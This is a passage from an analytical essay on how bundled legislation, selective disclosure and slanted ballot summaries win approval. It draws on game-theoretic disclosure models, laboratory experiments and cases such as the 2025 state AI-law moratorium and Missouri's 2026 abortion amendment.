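Many attachments are small repairs that involve no trickery. One aide told Reynolds and Hanson about homeowners in Louisiana who lacked clear title to their houses because of a nineteenth-century surveying error. Congress used to pass such public lands bills one by one with little trouble. After a handful of senators began to block them, the committees collected them into packages and looked for a must-pass bill to attach them to.

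Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees also described more scrutiny than appears in the public record. Leaders rarely added a provision that the responsible committee had not approved, and a sponsor who asked the day before the vote was too late. The committee's senior Democrat and senior Republican in both the House and the Senate also had to agree, which gave the minority party a veto over individual additions.

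Those four negotiators also traded. Each would agree to the rest of the bill only if it included one large item that the others might oppose. An omnibus bill negotiated this way contains things that each side dislikes but has knowingly accepted in exchange for something. Separate votes could destroy the bargain, because whichever party got its item first would have less reason to support the other's.

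This defense has limits. The interviewees were mostly insiders describing their own work, and agreement among four negotiators doesn't give an ordinary member time to read the bill. The additions were also somewhat more partisan than public laws as a whole, averaging 0.32 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 (all of a bill's cosponsors came from one party) to 1 (the cosponsors were evenly divided between the parties).

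*Strategic compromise, policy bundling and interest group power*, by Bellani, Fabella and Scervini (2023), formalizes the argument from compromise. In their model, a government proposes a reform with two parts, and an interest group favors one part and opposes the other. Both sides then lobby the legislature, which accepts or rejects the whole reform. The government does best to ask for less of the part the group opposes and more of the part the group favors, because the group will then fight less hard. Even a government that cared only about the opposed part would include some of the part the group favors.

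They tested this on education bills in California, Illinois and Texas from 2008 to 2013. Teachers' unions there tended to support reforms that widened access to education and oppose those meant to raise its quality. Stronger unions were associated with fewer quality reforms, but bundling quality reforms with access reforms offset this effect. This is a correlation in three states, and the bundled bills may have differed in other ways. The result still fits a package that compensates the people it disadvantages. A rider need not compensate them, because the benefits that help it pass may go to other people.

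Omnibus bills can also make painful decisions possible. James Jones, a former chairman of the House Budget Committee whom Krutz quotes, believed that Congress would not have cut the budget without a big package, though he did not recommend "a steady diet" of them. He was speaking of *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. A united majority party can pass such a bill without the minority's votes, so the minority can't block it as it can an ordinary spending package.

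### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025, House Republicans used a reconciliation bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, for most of President Trump's domestic agenda. Its main purposes were to extend tax cuts and fund defense and immigration enforcement. On May 11, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee released his committee's part of the text, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws on artificial intelligence (Hendrix, 2025, *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*). Axios (2025) observed that the bill let Republicans push through technology policies that are normally hard to pass on their own.

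Legislators contested the ban openly. When the House Energy and Commerce Committee met on May 13 and 14, the Democrat Frank Pallone offered an amendment to remove it. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025) records that the amendment lost 24–29 and that the committee then approved the section containing the ban 29–24. Another Democrat, Luz Rivas, tried and failed to have the ban removed in the Rules Committee, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

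The House Rules Committee proposed a closed rule for H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, so the House would not vote on any of the amendments members had submitted. House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 1* (2025) lists more than 180 of them. The rule also adopted the leaders' final changes automatically. The House took up the rule at 11:50 p.m. on May 21, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). It approved the rule 217–212 and passed the bill the next morning by a single vote.

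Twelve days later, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, wrote that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. The Washington Examiner reprinted her post, which placed the clause on pages 278 and 279. At a hearing on June 5, MeriTalk reported, she said she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security. Her colleague Mike Flood of Nebraska made a similar admission about another clause that would have limited judges' power to punish people for defying court orders.

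The schedule explains little in either case, though both could point to it. The final 1,037-page text reached the floor at 10:40 p.m., about eight hours before the vote, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025). But the AI ban had been public for eleven days, and a Democrat said he had raised it during the debate. Flood's clause had left committee three weeks before the vote, and one of the amendments blocked by the closed rule would have removed it. The article also pointed out that a bill's size is a convenient excuse for members who come to regret a vote. Nobody can check what Greene knew. If her account is true, her inattention mattered a great deal, because in a vote this close she could have defeated the bill or demanded that the leaders drop the ban.

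Senators could offer amendments. Some Republicans objected that their states already had valuable AI laws and that the Senate version of the ban put popular internet grants at risk. Ted Cruz, who led the effort to keep the ban, negotiated a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn then abandoned the deal and, with Democrat Maria Cantwell, proposed removing the ban. The Senate agreed 99–1 at 4:24 a.m. on July 1. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) records Thom Tillis as the only vote against.

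The near-unanimous result overstates the opposition to the ban. If only Tillis voted no, Cruz must have voted to remove his own provision. Senators who had been prepared to accept the ban had little reason to defend it once it was certain to lose.

Two other amendments that morning, one to change the bill's provisions on school vouchers and one to strike money for the White House budget office, failed on 50–50 votes. The right to amend thus helped remove an item that the majority could do without, but not items that its members were determined to keep. The bill still had a majority without the ban, and the Senate passed it the same day, 51–50, with the vice president breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version 218–214 on July 3, and the president signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

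In late 2025, after a ban on state AI laws had been defeated as part of another bill, House Republican leaders considered putting one into the annual defense authorization bill. Years earlier, an aide had described the defense bill to Reynolds and Hanson as "arguably the only remaining must pass annual authorizing bill". The leaders dropped the idea in December after members of both parties objected.

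### The right to sue over phone records

On November 12, 2025, President Trump signed a law that ended the longest government shutdown in US history. The law combined three of the regular spending bills with temporary funding for the rest of the government. It also contained a clause about senators' phone records, some of which federal investigators had obtained during special counsel Jack Smith's inquiry into Trump and the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol.

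The clause required that senators be told when investigators sought their data from a phone company, and it let senators who were not told sue the government. Each could claim at least $500,000, according to MEAWW's *House votes to repeal shutdown deal provision allowing senators to sue govt*. The right to sue applied retroactively to January 1, 2022, according to an official summary reproduced by Congress Docket, so it covered Smith's inquiry.

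Senate Majority Leader John Thune defended the clause as an answer to a violation of the separation of powers. A White House official said senators had kept the White House informed while drafting it. House members had no such warning. PBS News' *House votes to repeal new law that allows senators to sue government* reported that some House Republicans were angry enough to threaten the funding bill. But removing the clause would have sent the bill back to the Senate while the government stayed closed, and the House passed it unchanged.

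On November 19, the House voted on a separate bill to repeal the clause. The Congressional Record's *Repeal of Senate Notification Requirements Relating to Legal Process* gives the result as 426–0, with seven members not voting. Fox News counted 216 Republicans and 210 Democrats in favor. Many of them had voted for the clause a week earlier as part of the funding law.

Unlike Greene, the members who threatened the funding bill knew about the clause in time, so this is an almost pure example of the effect of a bad default. The unanimous vote is weaker evidence about the other members, because by then the clause had become an embarrassment and voting to repeal it carried no political risk for House members.

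The repeal bill reached the Senate on November 20, but it had no deadline and needed the votes of senators, who stood to benefit from the clause. In January 2026 the House attached the repeal to a new package of spending bills. This time the senators had to choose between a repeal they did not want and another lapse in funding, and they passed the package.

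## How a true but selective description wins approval

A selective description helps a proposer when the approver would refuse if she knew one more fact. The House members who threatened the funding bill in November 2025, by contrast, already knew which clause they disliked. Economic theory gives a reason to expect selective descriptions to fail. If the approver knows that the proposer has the facts, she can treat whatever he leaves out as bad news.

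### Why silence should fail

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) developed this argument. In Milgrom's version, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product, and a buyer decides how many units to buy. The salesman may conceal data or describe them vaguely, but he cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can try the product or the law forbids false advertising.

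Suppose a proposal has a quality score of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The proposer knows the score and can either prove it, without effort or expense, or say nothing. Suppose for now that the approver, like Milgrom's buyer, can vary how much support she gives, and that she gives support equal to the score she expects.

If all proposers kept silent, she would expect 2.5, and those with a 3 or a 4 would do better by proving it. Then only proposers with a 1 or a 2 would stay silent, so she would expect 1.5, and those with a 2 would prove it too.

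| Scores that stay silent | Average score behind silence | Scores worth proving |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this *unraveling*. The steps don't have to actually happen, because both sides can work through them in their heads. The approver ends up assuming that anything the proposer withholds is very unfavorable, which Milgrom calls extreme skepticism, so the proposer's best response is to disclose everything.

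The argument holds only if the approver can tell when something is missing. An empty field on a form is easy to notice, but the request "send the report" doesn't show that a second recipient has been left out, and a user who has never thought of a second recipient has no reason to suspect one.

### Where unraveling stops

Most approvers can also give fewer answers than Milgrom's buyer. Suppose the approver can only accept or refuse, and accepts if she expects a score of at least 3. Proposers with a 2, a 3 or a 4 all tell her, truthfully, that the score is "at least 2". The average of these scores is 3, so she accepts. Proposers with a 3 or a 4 could prove their score, but they gain nothing by doing so because she already accepts. A proposal with a score of 2 therefore passes, although she would refuse it if she knew the score.

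*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) analyzes games of this kind, which are essentially Milgrom's except that the approver has a limited number of answers. It gives conditions under which a proposer who withholds facts does as well as he could by committing to any test in advance. The proposer in the example does this well, since three quarters of proposals pass and no honest test could get more of them past this approver.

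She could still insist on proof. If proposers expect her to refuse any proposal not proven to be at least a 3, those with a 3 or a 4 will prove it, and the proposal with a 2 will fail. Both patterns are equilibria, so an approver who can only say yes or no benefits from a reputation for insisting on proof.

Silence is also less suspicious when the proposer may have had nothing to disclose. As *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) recounts, Dye showed in 1985 that the approver then cannot tell concealment from ignorance. In the earlier example of the approver who answers by degrees, suppose that half of all proposers do not know their score and cannot prove their ignorance. If informed proposers with a 1 or a 2 also keep silent, the average score among silent proposers is about 2.17, so a proposer with a 2 has no reason to disclose it. If only a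 tenth of proposers were uninformed, those with a 2 would disclose, but those with a 1 could still hide among the uninformed, and the approver would expect a silent proposer to have a score of about 1.46.

*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) finds in several models that unraveling fails when the approver doesn't know how much evidence the proposer has and the proposer cannot prove that he has no more. A duty to find out the facts can help the approver here, even without a duty to report them, because ignorance can then no longer explain the proposer's silence.

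Disclosure costs can also stop unraveling, but a small cost may not. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains possible unless the cost leaves some proposer worse off than if he had revealed the worst possible information for free. Suppose proof costs 0.6 in the example. A proposer with a 2 gets 1.4 if he proves it, so he will if the approver takes silence to mean a 1, but not if she expects silent proposers to average 1.5. Either expectation is correct if everyone shares it. If proof costs more than 1, he never discloses.

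In some settings any cost at all prevents full disclosure. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* considers a seller whose information is accurate but may be out of date, and who can pay to certify its age. Once information is old, a little more age hardly changes its value. A seller with very old information therefore gains almost nothing by proving that it isn't even older, and doesn't pay to certify it.

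A short description also has room for only a few of a proposal's many attributes. In one version of Milgrom's model, the salesman reports the data most favorable to his case and withholds the rest. Suppose a proposal has ten attributes, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the proposer can show only one. He will show a good one unless all ten are bad, which happens once in 1,024 cases. An approver who understands this expects 5.005 good attributes after seeing a good one, up from 5. If she wrongly assumes that he picked the attribute at random, she expects 5.5.

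She would learn much more by choosing the attribute herself. She should then expect 5.5 after a good result and 4.5 after a bad one. This is a reason to ask fixed questions, such as "Who will receive this?", rather than rely on a summary whose contents the proposer chooses.

### Silence and complexity in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people infer that withheld information is unfavorable, as unraveling requires. A sender could disclose or withhold private information, and a receiver had to guess it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average.

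When players learned the truth after every round, their behavior moved toward unraveling. Approvers outside the laboratory often don't get this feedback. For example, a user who approves an email may never find out that it also went to someone the description didn't mention.

*Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) describes a related experiment in which senders always had to report the truth but could choose how hard it would be to read. The main sessions had 294 participants, who played 30 rounds in randomly changing pairs and roles. In each round, the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 10 and chose a report length from 1 to 20. A report of length 1 was the number itself. For longer reports, the computer generated that many integers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. The receiver had 60 seconds to guess the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses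 and senders for high ones, and both learned the true number after each round.

Unraveling predicts short reports for every number above 1, because receivers should take a long report as an attempt to hide a low number. As predicted, over 72 percent of senders with a 9 or a 10 chose a length of 5 or less. But over 72 percent of those with a 1 or a 2 chose at least 15. On average, receivers overestimated a 1 by 1.18 and a 2 by 0.94, while they underestimated a 10 by only 0.40.

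Part of this gap is mechanical, since a receiver who misreads a 1 can only guess too high. But receivers also guessed too high when the number behind a long report was in the middle of the range. A model in which receivers make random addition mistakes but otherwise reason correctly did not predict that.

Most participants knew in general what long reports meant. When asked afterwards for the average number behind reports of length 16 to 20, they said 2.5, below the true average of 3.6, and only 12.6 percent overestimated it. Yet when they faced such reports during the game, they had guessed 4.2 on average.

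Jin and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to overconfidence. About a third of those who took a separate math test overestimated their score. A receiver who hurriedly adds twenty numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 rarely write long reports, but an overconfident receiver trusts the sum. With this overconfidence added, the model reproduced the high guesses in the middle of the range.

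Feedback helped receivers less with long reports than it had with silence. Their losses from long reports fell from about 18 percent of the best attainable payoff in the first ten rounds to about 13 percent in the last ten. Senders could have exploited receivers further. Senders with a 1 fell about 52 percent short of their best attainable payoff, mainly because they did not always choose long reports.

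Adding up integers is an artificial task, but these receivers had advantages that most approvers lack. They knew the sender's incentives, had played the sender's role themselves and could be certain the answer was in front of them. All the information Representative Greene needed was also in the bill she voted for.

Vague statements can work the same way. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) found that senders profited from true but vague messages because some receivers did not consider why a sender would be vague. Messages were easier to interpret when the rules required precision.

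Refusing everything complicated would still be a mistake. Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, model a designer who chooses the quality and complexity of a product that another party can accept or reject. In their model, products become more complex but also better when the two parties' interests are more closely aligned.

### Choosing what to investigate

A proposer can also influence which facts are discovered. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this can win over an approver who reasons perfectly and knows exactly what the proposer is trying to do.

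Suppose a proposal has a 30 percent chance of being good, and the approver accepts only if the chance is at least 50 percent. Without more information, she refuses. If the proposer commissions a perfectly accurate test, she accepts 30 percent of the time. He can raise that to 60 percent with a test that always passes good proposals and passes bad ones with probability 3/7. Out of 100 proposals, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. A proposal that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being good, which is just enough for her to accept it.

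| Test | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Approvals per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfectly accurate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Best for the proposer | 30 | 30 | 60 |

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate a defendant, and the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though the judge knows that only 30 percent are guilty.

The test works because the proposer loses nothing when a proposal fails, since the approver would have refused it anyway. The test removes 40 proposals that are certainly bad, which makes the rest look better. Like the politician who designs a test for a single voter, the proposer adds bad cases to the group that passes until the approver is only just willing to accept.

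The approver gains nothing from this test. If wrongly approving and wrongly refusing are equally bad for her, she decides correctly in 70 of 100 cases with or without it. She would do better if a binding rule required her to be 90 percent sure before approving. The proposer's best test would then pass the 30 good proposals and about 3 bad ones, and she would decide correctly in about 97 of 100 cases. Without such a rule, she could not credibly threaten to refuse a proposal that was 60 percent likely to be good.

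The proposer must be able to commit to the test. If the approver could not see which test the proposer had used, he would be tempted to switch to one that passes everything. She would expect this, so she would learn nothing from a pass and would refuse.

However, he does not have to promise to publish the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the outcome is the same if he can hide a result but not fake one, as long as she knows which test he ran. If he reports nothing, she concludes that the proposal failed the test. This is another case of unraveling.

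They give several examples of such commitments. Researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling anyone if they want to publish in major medical journals. Tobacco companies that commission outside studies on smoking can limit how precise the studies are but may find it difficult to suppress the results. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favors the accused. Someone who freely writes a request for approval makes no comparable commitment, because they can decide what to mention after seeing which facts are unfavorable.

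The example still sets a limit for proposers who cannot commit to a test. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the proposer a larger gain than a test he can commit to. When a proposal has a 0.3 chance of being good and the standard for approval is 0.5, no description can win more than 60 approvals in 100 from an approver who draws correct conclusions. A selective description can exceed that figure only if the approver fails to allow for what the proposer might have left out.

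### When the proposer also chooses the proposal

The prosecutor can choose the investigation but not the charge. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) adds persuasion to Romer and Rosenthal's model, so the proposer chooses both the policy and the test. Its main example is an interest group that drafts a bill and also lobbies for it.

The default is 0 and the proposer's ideal is 1. The approver's ideal is *θ*, which neither side knows at first. The proposal itself therefore reveals nothing about *θ*, whereas an approver who faces a better-informed proposer may also learn something from what he chooses to offer. Her loss is the square of the distance between the policy and *θ*, so she accepts a proposal *p* if

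E[(*p* − *θ*)²] ≤ E[*θ*²], which simplifies to *p*(*p* − 2E[*θ*]) ≤ 0.

She will accept any positive proposal up to twice her expected ideal. This is the same limit as in Romer and Rosenthal's model with a default of 0, except that her expected ideal replaces her known one.

Suppose *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. Her expected ideal is 0, so without more information she refuses every positive proposal. The proposer can commission a test that reveals only whether *θ* is above some cutoff *s*. If it is, her expected ideal is (1 + *s*)/2 and she accepts 1 + *s*. If it is not, the default stands. When the proposer's loss is also the square of the distance from his ideal, his expected loss is

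[(1 + *s*) + (1 − *s*)*s*²] / 2.

This is lowest at *s* = −1/3. He offers 2/3, and she accepts in two thirds of cases. Other amounts of information are worse for him:

| What the test reveals | Outcome | Average policy | Proposer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The default always stands | 0 | 1 |
| *θ*, to the approver only | She accepts an offer of 2/3 a third of the time | 0.22 | 0.70 |
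| *θ*, to both sides | He tailors the offer to *θ* | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Only whether *θ* is at least −1/3 | She accepts an offer of 2/3 two thirds of the time | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Kim and colleagues prove that no more elaborate test would serve the proposer better. He benefits from revealing the cases in which the approver wants to move well away from his ideal. He loses little in those cases, because the policy never falls below the default, and once they are ruled out, she is more willing to accept a high offer. More detail about the remaining cases would raise the policy in some and lower it in others. The average would at best stay the same, and he dislikes the risk.

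His dislike of risk also explains why the cutoff is below 0. A cutoff of 0 would give a higher average policy but more refusals. A proposer whose loss equaled the distance between the policy and his ideal would choose a cutoff of 0 and offer 1, even though he would be refused half the time.

The proposer does best by revealing partial information only if the two sides may disagree strongly. If the lowest possible *θ* in this example were −1/3 or higher, he would do best to reveal nothing. The approver would already accept a fairly high offer, and the proposer would not risk a refusal to get a higher one. If it is certain that both sides want to move in the same direction from the default, a proposer who dislikes risk never gains from revealing anything.

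The approver does not gain from the cutoff test. An offer of 2/3 leaves her indifferent, given what she knows. In half the cases she accepts, *θ* is below 1/3, and she would have refused if she had known that.

The proposer also needs only a single offer, not a menu of options like the one in Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden's model, because the test has already separated the cases in which the approver should accept from those in which she should refuse. He doesn't need to promise not to come back with a lower offer either, because after a refusal both sides know that no positive policy would suit her.

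The proposer needs to commit to the test. Suppose instead that he already knew *θ* and could prove it. Whenever *θ* was 1/2 or more, he would prove it and get 1 instead of 2/3. The approver would then expect a lower *θ* whenever he proved nothing, so she would accept less, and he would have a reason to prove somewhat lower values too.

This may not happen if the proposer has to fix his offer before he privately learns *θ*. Kim and colleagues note that there is then an equilibrium in which he reveals only whether *θ* is above the cutoff. With the offer fixed at 2/3, he would gain nothing by proving a higher *θ*.

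## How the wording of ballot questions affects votes

The sponsor of a ballot measure has to settle its legal text well before the vote, so anyone can compare the text with its official summary, but few voters do. Most rely on the summary, which is short and written by a state official or by the legislature that proposed the measure. In November 2026, Missourians voted on a constitutional amendment with eleven subsections, and the law limited its summary to 50 words, not counting articles.

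The writer of a summary can frame a proposal, such as by calling an estate tax a "death tax", or describe it selectively. In 2016, Pennsylvanians voted on whether judges should have to retire at 75. The original question included the existing retirement age of 70, but the final version left it out, so a proposal to let judges serve longer could look like a new age limit. The writer can also put an attractive item first and an unwelcome one further down, where a hurried voter may miss it.

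### Experiments on ballot language

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by showing different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. As the Franklin & Marshall College Poll's *Ballot initiatives how wording matters* explains, the groups are then alike except for the version they get. In September 2016, the pollsters used this method to test the original wording of the Pennsylvania question, the final wording and a plain-language alternative. Yost's *Ballot initiative experiment* used the same method on a later Pennsylvania question, about ending disaster emergencies, after Republican officials complained that the state had worded it unfairly.

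Burnett and Kogan (2015) found in a survey experiment that the language describing a measure can change enough votes to affect the outcome, even on contentious questions of individual rights. The effect was much smaller when respondents also learned which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. Voters who know where a trusted group stands have less need for the description. Hastings and Cann (2014) ran a similar experiment on ballot titles, also using a hotly contested issue, in *Ballot Titles and Voter Decision Making on Ballot Questions*.

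*Do Words Really Mean Things?*, which reports a survey experiment with 500 respondents, describes earlier results on ballot wording as mixed or inconclusive. Small samples may be part of the reason. If 250 people see each of two wordings and opinion is close to evenly divided, a difference of less than about 9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Detecting a 2-point difference would take almost 10,000 people, so an experiment that finds no effect may have missed one large enough to decide a close referendum.

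Survey respondents also haven't lived through a campaign on the question they are answering. California provided a test in a real election in 2010, when courts ordered changes to the ballot language of two propositions and Fresno County failed to make them. Its residents voted on the old wording while the rest of the state voted on the new one. Proposition 22 concerned the division of tax revenue between the state and local governments, and Proposition 23 would have overturned the state's global-warming law. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* used the accident to study how strongly wording affects votes and how far campaigns limit the effect. Fresno did not receive the old wording at random, and its voters may differ from other Californians, so the study added a survey with identical language in a place where neither proposition had attracted much attention.

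If endorsements and campaigns weaken the effect of wording, it should matter most for obscure measures. These are also the measures whose summaries people are least likely to challenge in court.

### Missouri's abortion amendment

A Missouri law banning most abortions took effect in 2022, after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. In 2024, voters narrowly approved an amendment protecting a right to abortion until fetal viability, roughly when a fetus could survive outside the womb. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Missouri court orders new wording for ballot measure* (2025), the Republican-led legislature responded in May 2025 by putting a repeal on the 2026 ballot. Ballotpedia's *Missouri Prohibit Abortion and Gender Transition Procedures for Minors Amendment (2026)* notes that no state's voters had ever decided whether to repeal such a right.

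The new amendment would have allowed abortion only in medical emergencies, for fetal anomalies, and in cases of rape or incest up to 12 weeks. It would also have banned gender transition surgery, puberty blockers and hormones for minors.

The legislature wrote its own summary, which did not mention the repeal. Its six items included "Ensure women's safety during abortions" and "Allow abortions for medical emergencies, fetal anomalies, rape, and incest". The amendment would have allowed those abortions, but the constitution already allowed them and many others. In a separate explanation for voters, Secretary of State Denny Hoskins wrote that a no vote would not amend the constitution to allow abortion in these cases, which was true because the constitution already did. Voters have to compare a proposed amendment with the existing constitution, and both texts made the constitution look much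 more restrictive of abortion than it was.

Anna Fitz-James sued in July 2025. The trial judge found the summary unfair because it didn't alert voters to the repeal, and sent it back to Hoskins, who revised it twice. The judge accepted the second revision. The Missouri Attorney General's Office called that wording "fair and accurate" and announced that no legal barriers remained. Fitz-James appealed, and on December 4 the appeals court replaced the summary with its own. The court's opinion, the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Anna Fitz-James v. Secretary of State Denny Hoskins, et al* (2025), reproduces every version:

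| Version | The 2024 right | Abortion in cases of rape or incest | Treatment of minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature, May 2025 | Not mentioned | "Allow", no time limit given | "Protect children from gender transition" |
| Hoskins, September 26 | Fourth item: "Amend Article I, section 36, approved in 2024" | "Allowing", no time limit given | "Prohibit sex-change procedures for children" |
| Hoskins, October 2 | Fourth item: "Repeal Article I, section 36, approved in 2024" | "Allow", no time limit given | "Prohibit sex-change procedures for children" |
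| Appeals court, December 4 | First item: repeal of "reproductive healthcare rights, including abortion through fetal viability" | "Allow", under 12 weeks | "Prohibit gender transition procedures for minors" |

Most of the court's objections concerned omissions. A voter who read "Article I, section 36" would not learn which right was at stake. The word "allow" falsely implied new access to abortion unless the summary also described the existing right. The summary also omitted the 12-week limit. It promised to "ensure" women's safety, but the clause it described only let the legislature pass laws for that purpose. The court also struck an item that promised to "guarantee" care for miscarriages and emergencies, because the constitution already protected access to that care and the amendment would only have barred the state from interfering with it.

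The judges moved the repeal from fourth place in the summary to first. They reasoned that the summary should start with the repeal because the legislature's own title for the amendment described it as repealing one section and replacing it with another. The new order probably helped opponents of the amendment, but any order would have helped somebody, and the title gave the court a standard that neither side in the lawsuit had invented.

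Word choice was harder to judge, because a loaded phrase may still describe the text accurately. Fitz-James objected to "sex-change procedures" as politically charged. The court rejected the phrase mainly because it suggested a narrower ban than the one in the text, and used the legislature's own term instead. The court refused her request to replace "repeal" with "eliminate" because "repeal" was accurate.

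Missouri's courts have corrected ballot summaries on many subjects. In *Dr. Anna Fitz-James v. John R. Ashcroft* (2023), the Missouri Court of Appeals considered six petitions for abortion rights. The secretary of state at the time had written that they would allow "dangerous, unregulated, and unrestricted abortions", although every version let the state regulate abortion to some degree. The court upheld a ruling that his summaries were unfair, and the state supreme court declined to take up the case, as KCUR's *Missouri abortion rights backers win* (2023) reported. In 2024, the appeals court rewrote a question about whether to "preserve funding of law enforcement personnel" because it did not mention that the money would come from court costs and fees. KCUR's *Missouri Supreme Court keeps in place rewritten ballot language for August vote* (2026) describes another rewritten summary, for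 a plan to replace the income tax with a larger sales tax. The plan's backers complained that the appeals court had exceeded its authority.

### The package that remained

The ruling changed the description of the 2026 amendment but left its provisions bundled together. Missouri limits an amendment to one subject, and Fitz-James argued that gender care for minors was unrelated to abortion. The court asked only whether each provision related to the measure's general subject, which it took to be reproductive health care. Gender transition treatment may affect the ability to have children, so it qualified. The court said such challenges rarely succeed. In 2018, it had let a measure combine limits on lobbyists' gifts with a new procedure for drawing legislative districts.

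Supporters then built much of their campaign on the transgender care provision, although Missouri already banned most such care for minors (Spoerre, 2026, *Transgender care takes center stage in Missouri Amendment 3 campaign*). This weakened the package. Writing the ban into the constitution would have made it harder to undo, but voters who only wanted a ban to exist could vote no and keep the current one.

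On November 3, 2026, Missourians rejected the amendment, and the 2024 abortion right remained in force, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026). *Missouri Poll* (New, 2026) reports that in a poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, 62 percent of Missourians opposed transgender treatment for minors, but only 8 percent of those who voted on the amendment called that issue the more important part of their decision. The amendment had to win over voters who supported legal abortion but opposed such treatment, and about 21 percent of them voted yes.

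Even the 21 percent may overstate what the package gained. Some of those voters might have voted for the abortion provisions alone, since a person can support legal abortion and still accept the amendment's limits. New, an opponent of abortion, concludes that adding the transgender provision may have been unwise. He also suggests that the addition confused people, because 29 percent of no voters found it difficult to understand what their vote would do. That figure doesn't show that confusion reduced support for the amendment, because yes voters may have been just as confused.

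### What the result can show about wording

Nobody voted on the legislature's original summary, so the defeat doesn't show whether the measure would have passed with it. Opponents also greatly outspent supporters, according to ABC News' *Trump’s agenda meets the ballot box as states vote on abortion* (2026), and New blames a bad year for conservatives nationally and the absence of Republican candidates for statewide office. The margin of defeat does set the minimum share of voters a different summary would have had to sway. If a measure loses by 4 points, more than 2 percent of voters would have had to switch from no to yes for it to pass, assuming the same people voted.

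Polls taken before the election are suggestive but have a similar problem. In *Top Line Results for February 2026 SLU/YouGov Poll*, Rogers and Warren (2026) showed 900 likely voters the proposed ballot language. Half supported the amendment and 39 percent opposed it, while 59 percent wanted abortion to be legal in the first 8 weeks of pregnancy, which the amendment would have prohibited in most cases. So at least 9 percent of respondents both supported the amendment and wanted abortion to be legal in those weeks. Some may have misunderstood the amendment, while others may have accepted the abortion ban to get the rest of the package. The poll can't separate the effect of selective description from that of bundling because the question included both.

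Spoerre (2026) reported in *Latest Missouri poll finds another razor thin margin ahead of November vote* that support had fallen 7 points to 43 percent by August, with 44 percent opposed. That drop is slightly larger than sampling error would usually produce. The court had rewritten the summary before either poll, so the campaign and the national mood are more likely explanations than the change in wording.

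Comparing two elections is also weak evidence of how wording affects votes. Pennsylvania's original question about judges' retirement, which stated the current retirement age, remained on the ballot in the April 2016 primary, although officials did not treat the result as binding. Voters narrowly rejected it, then in November narrowly approved a version that omitted the current age. The omission may well have decided the outcome, but many more people vote in a presidential election than in a primary. Voters also sometimes approve a measure that is accurately summarized. In 2020, Missouri's appeals court rewrote the summary of a redistricting amendment to make clear that it would undo part of a reform voters had approved two years earlier, and the amendment still narrowly passed.

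### Ohio and Utah

Ohio's supreme court was more lenient in 2024. A citizens' group had proposed an amendment to take redistricting away from politicians and ban maps that favored a party. The state's Republican-majority Ballot Board wrote in its summary that the new commission would be "required to gerrymander" districts. The court upheld this wording 4–3. The amendment required the parties' seats to match their statewide support, and the majority held that drawing districts for this purpose fit a dictionary definition of gerrymandering. The court ordered the board to rewrite only two of the eight disputed passages. The summary's opening said the amendment would repeal protections that voters had approved in 2015 and 2018. Missouri's appeals court later required a similar opening, but in Ohio, opponents of the measure wrote it. Voters rejected the amendment by about 54 to 46 percent.

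Utah's courts went further than Missouri's. In August 2024 the state's legislators proposed Amendment D, which would have given them the power to change or repeal any law passed by citizens' initiative. Legislative leaders wrote a ballot question that asked whether to "strengthen the initiative process". It put a ban on foreign influence first and described the new power only as "clarifying" the ability of voters and legislators to amend laws. A judge declared the amendment void in September, and the state supreme court agreed, because the question did not fairly present the amendment and because the legislature had failed to publish the text in newspapers as the constitution required. It was too late to remove the question from the ballot, but votes on it had no effect.

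If a court only rewrites a slanted ballot summary, the proposer risks little by writing one, since the worst outcome is a fair summary. A 2025 Missouri law lowered the risk further by giving the secretary of state up to three revisions before a trial judge may write a summary. Voiding the measure deters slanted summaries, but it also denies a vote to people who understood the proposal and wanted it.

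## Why a wary approver refuses good proposals

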